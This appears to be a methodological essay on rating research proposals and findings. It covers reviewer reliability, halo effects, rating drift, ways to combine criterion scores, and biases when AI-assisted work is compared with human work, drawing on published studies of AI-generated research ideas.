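- In *rTaste*, six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed five experiments at a time and ranked them. Other AI systems then ran all of the experiments and judged their value. The models' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would have, but the study did not show that they were better than simply taking the experiment that the model had written first.
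- Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how efficiently models choose experiments on eight AI development tasks. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing that the best human expert on each task needed to reach the same score. These tasks give quick, measurable feedback, which a reviewer of a safety proposal doesn't have.

AI judges have done better on finished papers. In *Just Ask the Model*, GPT-5 Pro agreed with human evaluators almost as much as they agreed with each other on several of The Unjournal's criteria, although it used too narrow a range of scores. In early results from The Unjournal's *Public Research Evaluation*, the model's overall ratings put 40 papers in a similar order to the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.67), but the scores themselves agreed poorly (an alpha of 0.12).

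### How many reviewers a score needs

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the works:

ICC = variance between works / (variance between works + variance from reviewers)

If the works differ with a variance of 0.34 and reviewers add another 0.66, the ICC of a single reviewer's score is 0.34.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, and researchers should state which one they used. Suppose one reviewer scores three works 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The ICC for consistency is 1 because the order and spacing match. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.33 because it also counts the difference in strictness. Consistency is enough for ranking works when the same reviewers score all of them, but absolute agreement is needed when different reviewers score different works.

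Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.40. This may be too high. Small studies tended to report higher agreement than large ones, probably because journals rarely publish small studies with poor agreement. The average was 0.23 when calculated with a method that gives large studies more weight.

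The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k reviewers from r, the reliability of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This follows because averaging shrinks only the reviewers' individual errors. Solving for k gives the number of reviewers needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For r = 0.34 and a target of 0.8, k = (0.8 × 0.66) / (0.34 × 0.2) = 7.8, so each work needs eight reviewers, or between 7 and 11 given the confidence interval.

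| Reliability of one reviewer | Average of two | Average of four | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 14 |
| 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3 |

The last row is roughly what one grant-review experiment implies. Bornmann and colleagues describe how a small number of expert readers each scored every proposal in their specialty. Their ratings of the applicants reached a reliability of 0.88 with an average of 4.3 readers per proposal. By the formula, a single reader would have had about 0.63. A study with few reviewers could copy this design by giving each person many works from one narrow area.

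Blinding probably won't make reviewers agree more. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant effect, though only 3 of the 44 reliability figures in their analysis came from reviews that hid the authors' names.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so it doesn't apply to people who have discussed the work.

Eight reviewers per work is a sensible target for picking individual winners, but for comparing two groups it is better to add works than reviewers when there is a choice, as long as enough works get a second reviewer to measure agreement. Suppose a study can collect 240 reviews per group and r is 0.34. With eight reviews for each of 30 works, the standard error of the group's average is 1.8 times as large as with one review for each of 240 works. Few studies can include 240 works per group, because a work often takes more effort to produce than to review. Each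 reviewer should also score a similar number of works from both groups, so that strict reviewers don't lower one group's average more than the other's.

### Detecting a halo effect

A reviewer who likes a proposal may score it highly on every criterion. Because of this halo effect, the scores look like independent evidence when they mostly reflect one overall impression.

The simplest warning sign that reviewers may not be judging each criterion separately is that their ratings rise and fall together. In The Unjournal's data, Reinstein found that a single underlying factor accounted for 57% of the variation in seven ratings, although no evaluator gave the same score for all of them. The most closely correlated individual criteria were real-world relevance and relevance to global priorities, at 0.69.

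These figures don't prove a halo, because careful researchers may really be better at several things at once. To separate the two explanations, designers can compare two correlations:

- the correlation between one reviewer's novelty score and the same reviewer's soundness score
- the correlation between one reviewer's novelty score and a different reviewer's soundness score for the same work

A real link between two qualities affects the correlation between their scores whether the same reviewer or different reviewers rate them, but a reviewer's general impression of a paper affects it only when that reviewer rates both. If the correlation is 0.6 with the same reviewer and 0.2 with different reviewers, most of the apparent link comes from personal impressions.

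This comparison can't detect a halo effect that all reviewers share, such as being impressed by fluent prose. An experiment can detect it by using two versions of a proposal that differ only in how well the text reads, and showing each version to different reviewers. If the polished version also gets higher scores for soundness, there is a halo effect.

A criterion can correlate strongly with the overall score because reviewers give it a lot of weight, and not only because of a halo effect. In TASTE, five AI models' judgments of which proposal was more important correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their overall preferences. But their judgments of novelty were almost unrelated to their preferences, and they tended to prefer the less tractable proposal. A general impression of a proposal should have raised its ratings on all three criteria, so the models probably gave importance a lot of weight.

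Reviewers can reduce halo effects by scoring all the works on one criterion before starting the next, or by having different people score different criteria.

### When the same reviewer changes their mind

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea on nine scales, giving 7,938 ratings across both rounds. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know it would return.

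The unchanged idea's average overall score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so this could be chance. The evidence that individual judgments were unstable is clearer. The intraclass correlation between a person's first and second scores for the idea was 0.59, and one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. Clarity was among the least stable criteria and originality among the most stable. The researchers' weighting of the criteria did not change significantly.

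Even a small drift in ratings can make a system seem to have improved. Zhang, Wang and Chen used the first-round ratings to tune the AI system that selected the ideas. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more than that. After correction for this drift, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than in the first round. The interval around this figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped a little.

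The best protection against drift in reviewers' standards is to mix AI-assisted and unassisted work in every session, so that any drift affects both groups equally. If reviewers rate one group in spring and the other in autumn, drift can't be separated from a real difference between the groups.

If the ratings must be spread over time, the designers can repeat some works unchanged in each round, as Zhang, Wang and Chen recommend. One repeated work isn't enough for a small panel. In the Duke study, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so with ten reviewers the estimated drift would have a standard error of 0.7. Several repeated works per reviewer would give a better estimate and show how consistent each person is.

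Reviewers can also change their scores because the field has moved on. TASTE's researchers worked between March and June 2026 but were told to judge every proposal as if it were February 1, 2026. With a fixed date, a proposal doesn't lose marks for novelty because someone published the same idea in May.

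## Combining the scores

The invented proposal for detecting deliberate mistakes scored 3 for novelty, 5 for feasibility, 4 for importance, 2 for expected effectiveness and 2 for soundness of method. Whether it counts as a good proposal depends on how the study's designers combine the five scores into an overall judgment.

| Rule | What the designers do | Verdict on this proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Ask the reviewer to judge the whole proposal directly. | 3 or 4 on TASTE's form, depending on how the reviewer treats a flaw that is easy to fix |
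| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add the results. | 3.2 with equal weights |
| Product | Multiply the scores and take the fifth root, which returns the result to the original scale. | 3.0 |
| Minimum standard | Reject anything that scores below 3 for soundness. | Rejected |
| No single verdict | Report all five scores. | Practical and important, but the experiment can't answer its question |

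Equal weights are still a choice, because a topic counts for more when more criteria cover it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark for AI-written research reports that takes a plain average of four measures as the final score. Two of the four are about citations, so citations make up half of the score. Similarly, if feasibility is one of five equally weighted criteria, splitting it into "time" and "budget" raises its share from a fifth to a third.

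Hwang and colleagues also compared the benchmark with experts' judgments. Experts' overall preferences worked best for comparing whole systems, but checking the individual measures required separate ratings, so a study needs both.

### Sums and products

A high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another much more easily in a weighted sum than in a product. Suppose one proposal scores 9 out of 10 for importance and 2 for feasibility, and another scores 5 for both. The first has the higher arithmetic mean (5.5 against 5), but the second has the higher geometric mean, which is the square root of the product (5 against 4.2).

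Multiplying two scores makes sense when one is the value of success and the other is its probability. Reviewers score importance on the assumption that the work succeeds, so multiplying it by the probability of success gives the expected value. If feasibility scores of 2 and 5 mean a 20% and 50% chance of success, the first proposal has an expected value of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 and the second 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. LMCA's product of strength and centrality has a similar justification, since both are proportions.

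Scores from 1 to 5 usually aren't proportional to what they measure, so multiplying them can produce a ranking that depends on how the scale is numbered. A proposal with scores of 5 and 1 has a product of 5, and a second proposal with two scores of 2 has a product of 4. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 and 1, and the second proposal would rank higher. A weighted sum ranks the proposals the same way on both scales. Designers who want to multiply should therefore ask for the chance of success as a percentage, and for importance on a scale where 8 is worth twice as much as 4.

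Multiplying the scores is also wrong if work can be valuable despite a zero on one criterion. An exact replication has no novelty, but it may be the most useful response to a doubtful finding.

If the scores are multiplied, designers have to combine them for each work before averaging over a group. For example, suppose one proposal scores 9 and 1 on two criteria and another scores 1 and 9. Together they average 5 on both criteria, as would two proposals that score 5 on everything. But the geometric mean of each proposal's scores is 3 in the first group and 5 in the second.

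### Correctness as a minimum standard

Adding the scores lets high scores on other criteria make up for low correctness. Suppose a false finding gets 1 for correctness and 5 on four other criteria, while another finding gets 4 on all five. With equal weights, the false finding averages 4.2 and the other 4.0. Multiplying the scores reverses this ranking, but a finding with serious errors can still rank higher. If the first finding had scored 2 for correctness, its geometric mean would be 4.2, compared with 4.0 for the other.

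It is better to require a minimum level of correctness, then compare the works that reach it on the other criteria. Novelty doesn't make a false result useful. Above the minimum, a few more correct details rarely matter much.

The standard should apply to the main claim. LMCA's rubric allows for critiques that contain a false aside but still refute their target. Works that nobody has checked for correctness need their own category, since they have neither passed nor failed.

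Designers also need to decide how to treat works that fail. In a hypothetical study, 20 of 40 AI-assisted findings pass, with an average of 4.2 on the other criteria, and 36 of 40 unassisted findings pass, with an average of 3.8. If the designers drop the failures, the AI-assisted group scores higher. If they count each failure as a 1, it scores lower, at 2.6 to 3.5. Any study that compares only the works that passed has this problem, because it ignores how many failed in each group.

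Small scoring errors matter more under a strict cut-off. Suppose that a finding deserves 3.5, the minimum is 3, and reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single reviewer would fail the finding 31% of the time. If any of three reviewers can veto it, it would fail 67% of the time. Averaging the three scores would reduce this to 19%. A veto should at least require the reviewer to name an error that a second reviewer can confirm.

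### The weight at which a verdict reverses

The choice of weights can also decide which of two groups wins. In this invented example, AI-assisted proposals lead by 0.8 points on novelty and trail by 0.5 on feasibility. If novelty has weight w and feasibility has the rest, then

combined lead = 0.8 × w − 0.5 × (1 − w)

The lead is zero when novelty's weight, w, is 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 38%. AI-assisted work has the higher combined score only if w is greater than that.

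| Weight on novelty | Combined lead of AI-assisted work |
|---|---|
| 20% | −0.24 |
| 38% | About 0 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.41 |

The differences are uncertain. If each has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for AI-assisted work's combined lead includes zero when novelty's weight is between about 12% and 60%, a range that includes an even split. AI-assisted work is clearly behind below that range and clearly ahead above it.

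The reversal point also depends on whether the designers standardize the scores by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of scores on that criterion. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.6 points for novelty and 0.5 for feasibility. AI-assisted work then leads by half a standard deviation on novelty and trails by a whole one on feasibility, so it would need a weight of more than 67% on novelty to win. Both methods are defensible, and the designers have to choose one beforehand.

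Asking for an overall score doesn't avoid the problem, because the reviewers then supply the weights. Whoever recruits the panel can therefore determine which work ranks higher, probably without knowing it. If half of the panel gives novelty a weight of 60% and the other half gives it 20%, the average is 40% and AI-assisted work leads by 0.02. If two-thirds of the panel gives it 20% and the rest give it 60%, the average falls to 33% and AI-assisted work trails by 0.07.

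### What reviewers seem to weigh

In TASTE, weighing the criteria differently caused 21% of disagreements, almost as many as differing expectations about facts (23%). Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. These shares are approximate, because Baig and colleagues had an AI model assign a main cause to each of 129 disagreements, and many probably had more than one.

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not change anyone's priorities. In one case, a researcher's first choice was a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. She thought it was the simplest and most basic first step. Her partner marked it down for lack of novelty and preferred another proposal. Neither changed their ranking after they explained their reasons to each other.

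TASTE's researchers tended to prefer proposals that AI models judged to be more novel and less feasible. A preference for novelty alone could produce both correlations, without any dislike of feasible work, because ambitious projects are often both newer and harder. For example, if novelty correlates at 0.45 with the researchers' preferences and at −0.8 with feasibility, feasibility would correlate at −0.36 with their preferences even if they ignored it.

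TASTE's lenient instructions about scope would also have made feasibility matter less, and just three people supplied most of the labels. A designer therefore can't infer from the correlations what weights safety researchers in general would use.

Kitch and Shah (2026) analyzed 75,859 reviews of machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference in *Learning What Evaluators Value*. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 for contribution, soundness and presentation, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Contribution accounted for 47% of the three criteria's combined power to predict the overall score. Soundness had the next largest share, and presentation the smallest.

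In one respect, the reviewers behaved more as if they were multiplying the scores than taking a weighted sum. An extra point on one criterion counted for more when the other scores were high, as it would in a product. It raised the predicted overall score by only about 0.4 points when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. A weighted sum would have given the same increase in both cases.

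The 47% measures how well contribution predicts the overall score, so a designer couldn't copy it as a weight. A halo effect may also have inflated it.

### Commensuration bias

In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, Lee (2015) named the problems that can arise when reviewers combine their assessments of different qualities into a single judgment. She is mainly concerned that some criteria systematically get too much weight, which can distort what gets published and funded. For example, she argues that journals overvalue significance, so results that seem insignificant go unpublished and the literature becomes misleading. Reviewers can also weigh the criteria differently from one another, even with the same instructions.

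Commensuration bias may be impossible to eliminate. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into a collective one, to argue that grant reviewers often can't avoid it.

One possible remedy is to tell reviewers how to combine their scores. The organizers of the AAAI conference tried this in 2013, hoping to favor exciting but imperfect papers over safe ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and a paper deserved a strong accept if it had "a 5 or 6 in some category, no 1 in any category." Many reviewers ignored the rule, and *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) points out that a clearly written paper could qualify while being below average in everything else.

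Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. They assume that each reviewer has some mapping from criterion scores to an overall score, and that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the result. They then look for the single mapping f that fits everyone's reviews best, by minimizing

the sum over all reviews of |overall score given − f(criterion scores)|

Finally, they replace each reviewer's overall score with the one f gives for that reviewer's own criterion scores. A reviewer who thinks a paper is novel but short on experiments keeps both opinions, and only their relative weight in the overall score changes.

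There are other ways to measure the misfit, such as squaring the differences. Within the family that they consider, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that only the sum of absolute differences has three properties they want:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, so does f.
- Efficiency: if one paper's overall scores, put in order, are all at least as high as another's, f doesn't rank it lower.
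- Strategyproofness: reviewers can't pull f closer to their own view by exaggerating.

The proof covers a simplified case in which everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criterion scores. In this case, f gives each paper the median of its overall scores. Suppose five reviewers agree that a paper is very novel but has few experiments, and give it overall scores of 3, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The learned score is 4, and it would still be 4 if the two most favorable reviewers raised their scores to 10.

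This makes exaggeration pointless, but the method only reduces differences between reviewers and keeps the priorities most of them share. If a whole field overvalues novelty, the learned mapping will too, so it can't correct the systematic bias that most concerned Lee. It may also capture the majority's view imperfectly. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between some of the desired properties and how well the method captures what most reviewers agree on.

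Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a conference could learn separate mappings for groups such as theorists and applied researchers, but this may not always help. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), an experiment in which people evaluated referee reports, separate mappings for different types of evaluator fit the data no better than a shared one.

Learned mappings can change many decisions. When Noothigattu and colleagues applied theirs to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, the conference had accepted 79.2% of the papers that the mapping selected. Kitch and Shah learned a mapping from the ICLR reviews with a related method. The typical review's overall score was about 0.8 points away from the one its criterion scores implied, and 1% of reviews were more than 3 points away. Replacing the reviewers' overall scores with the implied ones would change about 16% of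 decisions, assuming the conference simply accepts the papers with the highest average scores.

In reality, senior reviewers called area chairs make the decisions. Kitch and Shah also note that a reviewer may have a good reason to depart from the mapping, such as a serious problem that none of the three criteria covers. The 16% therefore includes some sensible judgments as well as bias.

AI reviewers can be more consistent than human reviewers, but they may still use the wrong weights. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reviewed ICLR 2024 papers, the variation that a common mapping from individual scores to overall scores couldn't explain was about a quarter of that in human reviews. But GPT-4o's mapping differed from the human one.

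A rating study usually has too few reviews to learn its own mapping from criterion scores to an overall score. The ICLR form has only 64 possible combinations of criterion scores, and there were more than 75,000 reviews. A study with three reviews for each of 60 findings has 180 reviews, and a form with five criteria scored from 1 to 5 has 3,125 combinations. The study's designers will have to choose a simpler rule.

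### LMCA's weights

Cooper and colleagues publish an explicit set of weights for LMCA. They use it to measure how far an AI judge's ratings of a critique are from an expert's:

| Part of the rating | Weight on the judge's error |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 50% |
| Strength × centrality | 20% |
| Correctness | 10% |
| Clarity | 10% |
| Dead weight | 5% |
| Single issue | 5% |

If the expert scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall scores count, each with half the weight. Cooper and colleagues reason that when an expert can't tell what a critique means, the expert's other scores are unreliable.

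For example, one expert gave the bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. They agreed on everything else, so the model's error was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73, where 0 is perfect agreement.

These weights would work badly as a formula for quality. The worthless objection is clear, has no padding and sticks to one issue, so the formula would give it 0.20 even using the ratings of the expert who scored it 0 overall. LMCA's raters avoid this by starting from the product of strength and centrality.

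### Fixing the weights in advance

The designers should choose their rule and weights before anyone sees a score, and publish them with a date. The weights should depend on the study's purpose. A funder with a fixed budget might weight feasibility heavily, while a workshop looking for new directions might give it very little weight.

People find it hard to name a percentage for each weight. Choosing between invented proposals is easier, so the designers can ask the intended users of the results to do that instead. If users are indifferent between a proposal that scores 4 for novelty and 3 for feasibility and one that scores 3 and 5, one point of novelty is worth two points of feasibility to them. That makes the weights 67% and 33%. Asking several such questions will show whether their answers are consistent. If different users want very different weights, the designers can test that range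 of weights later.

For most comparisons of AI-assisted and unassisted work, the reviewers' overall score is probably the best main result, because it can reflect strengths and faults that the form leaves out. A weighted sum with weights fixed in advance is a useful check, along with a minimum standard for correctness if reviewers can assess correctness. If the two results disagree, the report should include both and not choose between them afterwards.

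The report should also give the difference on every criterion, with its uncertainty, so that readers can apply their own weights. If one group leads on every criterion, it wins under any weighted sum. Otherwise, the designers can double each weight in turn and see whether the winner changes. If AI-assisted work in the invented example also leads by 0.1 on importance, it leads by 0.13 overall with three equal weights. Doubling the weight on novelty raises the lead to 0.30, and doubling the weight on importance leaves it at about 0.13. Doubling the weight on feasibility puts AI-assisted work 0.03 behind.

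With only novelty and feasibility, a single number is enough. If the designers had decided beforehand to accept any novelty weight from 20% to 50%, the combined lead of the AI-assisted proposals would range from −0.24 to 0.15. The designers should then report that these proposals were more novel and less feasible, and that they score higher overall only if novelty gets more than 38% of the weight.

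## How criteria can favor AI-assisted or human work

The invented AI-assisted proposals led by 0.8 points on novelty. Before anyone decides how much weight that lead deserves, they need to know where it came from. The ideas may have been more original, or something about the texts may have made reviewers score them higher. In the earlier notation, q is a work's true quality and b is the error that all reviewers share, so the expected gap between two groups is

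expected gap = (difference in average q) + (difference in average b)

The second part is bias, which can't be reduced by adding reviewers. Most of the evidence on it comes from comparing human work with work produced entirely by AI, because few studies have compared AI-assisted researchers with unassisted ones.

### The first large experiment

In 2024, Si and colleagues ran the first head-to-head comparison of research ideas by human experts and by an AI system. Each of 49 researchers chose one of seven topics about prompting language models, such as safety or coding, and wrote up one idea within ten days. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 49 ideas on matching topics. The paper's first author also hand-picked 49 ideas from the agent's output, 17 of which the agent had picked too. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 blinded reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

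| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall score | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested the score gaps between AI and human ideas in three ways, counting each review, then each idea, then each reviewer as one data point. Novelty was the only criterion on which both AI groups beat the human ideas in all three tests. The hand-picked AI ideas also led on excitement in all three, but their lead on the overall score just missed significance when each idea was one data point. The gaps in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily be due to chance.

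Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas only on feasibility, which barely correlated with the overall score (0.10, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement).

To hide differences in style between human and AI ideas, everyone used the same template, and a language model then rewrote every idea in a single style. The first author checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

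Rewriting removes differences in tone and formatting, but not in what the writers chose to include. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Changing the style also couldn't fix reviewers' complaints that some AI ideas were vague about implementation or used unsuitable datasets.

### Copies that looked new

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that an AI-written text was plagiarized and to look for the source. The experts read 50 texts, including 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system and the four examples that team had published. Gupta and Pruthi then asked each supposed source's authors to confirm the match. They counted 12 of the 50 texts (24%) as copied or heavily borrowed. Including the plagiarism claims they couldn't verify raises the share to 36%.

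Two of the four published examples were among the 12. One of the two proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". Each step of its method matched a 2023 paper that called the same thing a "weighted adjacency matrix". Si and colleagues' reviewers hadn't noticed the match.

By a rough calculation, copying could account for the AI ideas' entire novelty lead in the 2024 experiment. The published counts imply that 9 of the 40 proposals from Si and colleagues' system were copies. The calculation assumes that the same share of the AI ideas in the experiment were copies, that reviewers gave them the average novelty score of 5.64, and that a reviewer who knew the source would have given them a 2. The AI average would then fall to 4.82, eliminating the lead over the human ideas. If the same share of the human ideas were also copies, their average would fall to 4.20, and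 the AI ideas would still lead by about 0.6.

Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written texts for comparison, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Experts who expect plagiarism may also find too much of it. In four cases, a source's author lowered the score by two points or more, although the final count accounts for these changes.

Software can't yet replace a person's search for the source of a copied work. In tests with deliberately copied proposals, two language models recognized about 89% of them when given the source paper, but only 51% and 69% when they had to find it themselves. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may search better. A study that scores novelty should have someone look for possible sources of every work, whether AI-assisted or human, using the same tools.

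### Comparisons from 2026

Later results depend heavily on who judges. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, eight projects each had one plan by a specialist and three by AI systems, all roughly a page long. Four human reviewers gave the human and AI plans almost the same average score, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human plans.

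| Criterion | AI plans' lead with human reviewers | AI plans' lead with AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Choice of methods | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Resources and tools | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.1 | 0.6 |

With only eight projects, the differences in the human reviewers' scores could all be due to chance. The AI reviewers gave nearly every AI plan full marks for clarity. They didn't seem to give higher scores to plans from their own company's models, so the high marks probably reflect something that AI plans have in common.

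The AI plans had their biggest lead where the specialist had put little work into the human plan. One human plan scored only 2.4. The study reports a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI lead, but part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. Still, a study should control how much time the human writers spend.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 proposals that student teams wrote with AI and 34 that they wrote without it. Human reviewers rated the two groups about equally, and both groups improved when the teams revised their proposals. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, above all for "broad applicability". The two groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so if one group had more promising questions, this could hide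 an effect of AI or look like one.

AI judges have also disagreed with experts about novelty. According to *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel and tended to break ties in favor of AI text. When picking the less obvious question, experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and AI judges agreed with each other 52% of the time, but an expert and an AI judge agreed as little as 22% of the time. An AI judge shouldn't decide a comparison between AI and human work unless human reviewers have rated a sample of each.

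### What safety research adds

Very little evidence comes from safety research itself. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program without telling the selectors. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

An AI system wrote 40 proposals about AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their developers. One member of the team narrowed these down to three, and two colleagues picked the final two. They also reformatted the text and made small edits. Nobody noticed that AI had written either proposal. One came last, and the other, about whether an AI agent could fool the model that summarizes its reasoning, came 37th out of 74.

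Two proposals are too few to support a firm conclusion. If AI proposals were as good as the human ones, both would still rank 37th or lower about 26% of the time. We also can't infer much from the results about the other 38 proposals, which the team had rejected. Nobody asked the selectors to guess which proposals were AI-written, so they might have recognized them if they had been looking. Baig and colleagues think the result partly reflects real ability in language models and partly the limits of a quick review, since selectors had at most 30 minutes per proposal.

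Their other comparison, in which AI and human proposals each won about half the time, involved more proposals but very unreliable judgments. Suppose a reviewer picks the better proposal with probability a. Two independent reviewers then agree with probability

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two reviewers each have a 60% chance of picking the better proposal in a pair, and they judge independently, they agree only 52% of the time. If the AI proposal is better in 80% of the pairs, it wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the comparisons. Both figures are close to the 50% that coin tosses would give, even though the AI proposal is usually better.

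The same kind of test also found a tie between the team's elaborate proposal-writing system and a plain language model. The two may be equally good, or the test may be too insensitive to detect a difference. Baig and colleagues also suspect that their style rules helped the AI, because only certain kinds of ideas fit the required format. Removing the proposals they thought had benefited didn't change the result.

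### Polish and length

Polish is the first thing to check for, because it should raise the score for clarity but not for soundness. To find out whether it explains a gap between AI-assisted and human works, designers can make a plain and a polished version of works from each group, as in the earlier test for a halo effect, and show the two versions to different reviewers. If AI-assisted works lead by 0.5 points on soundness in their original form but by only 0.1 when every work is in plain prose, the writing accounts for about 0.4 of the lead.

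The effect of length should be checked separately. In the 2024 experiment, the AI ideas were 284 words longer on average. If novelty scores within each group rose by 0.1 points per 100 extra words, length would account for about 0.28 of the AI ideas' 0.80-point lead on novelty. The designer has to estimate this slope within each group, because length and authorship change together between the groups and their effects can't be separated.

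Longer texts may also be better, for example because they describe the experiments more fully. Cutting the longer works to the same length as the shorter ones and having new reviewers score them will show whether the extra text affected the scores, but not whether that effect was justified. Giving everyone the same word limit is simpler. TASTE's benchmark proposals were roughly 280 words long, which left little room for padding.

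### Reviewers who guess the author

LMCA's raters often recognized AI writing, and so did the reviewers in the physics study, who correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. ChatGPT had corrected the specialists' grammar, but many clues remained. Reviewers took round-number timelines, tidy five-step plans and missing citations as signs of AI. They took "we", references to particular papers and odd jargon such as "blobs" as signs of a human.

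Reviewers' guesses about which work is AI-assisted cause no bias if they don't affect scores. As with the earlier anchors that name a kind of author, a penalty for suspected AI work causes bias only if reviewers suspect one group more often. The physics reviewers suspected 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human ones, so a one-point penalty would lower the AI plans' average score by 0.51 points relative to the human plans' average. If reviewers can't tell the groups apart, as in Si and colleagues' small trial, the penalty doesn't bias the comparison.

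Most of the AI critiques that LMCA's raters saw were weak, so the raters had a reason to expect little from AI critiques. But Cooper and colleagues chose many of these critiques because the best AI judges disagreed about them, so the sample wasn't typical and doesn't show that AI critiques are weak in general.

AI-assisted work may be harder to spot than work produced entirely by AI. A classifier that Chen and colleagues trained could tell AI-assisted proposals from unassisted ones only 66–67% of the time, though a human reviewer might notice other clues.

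Reviewers should score the work before they guess its author, and say how sure they are of the guess. The physics reviewers guessed first, which may have influenced their ratings. Changing the order made no real difference to the AI reviewers' ratings, but nobody tested this with the human reviewers.

Researchers can measure how much reviewers penalize suspected AI work by changing the clues to authorship while keeping the content the same. For example, one version of a plan could say "the team" and "three months", and the other "we" and "thirteen weeks". If the second version scores higher for soundness, reviewers are probably penalizing suspected AI work. Comparing the scores of suspected and unsuspected works wouldn't show the size of the penalty, because reviewers may suspect AI when a plan is bad.

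### Picking the best of many

Si and colleagues' study compared an AI agent's best ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. Each of the 49 human writers submitted one idea, and 37 came up with theirs on the spot. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

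Selection alone can create a large apparent gap between two equally good writers if one submits a first attempt and the other chooses from ten. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten works is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. People can't reliably identify the best one, but if their judgment correlates at 0.5 with quality, the work they pick will still average about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean.

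The two AI groups in the 2024 experiment came from the same pool of ideas and differed only in who picked them. The ideas picked by hand had an overall score of 5.34, and those picked by the agent had 4.85. That difference is almost three times the gap between the agent's picks and the ideas written by humans.

Comparisons can also favor human work. *IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with ideas that researchers had already turned into papers, which leaves out ideas that failed early or nobody pursued. This may be one reason the AI proposals trailed in *IdeaTaste* but not in the 2024 experiment.

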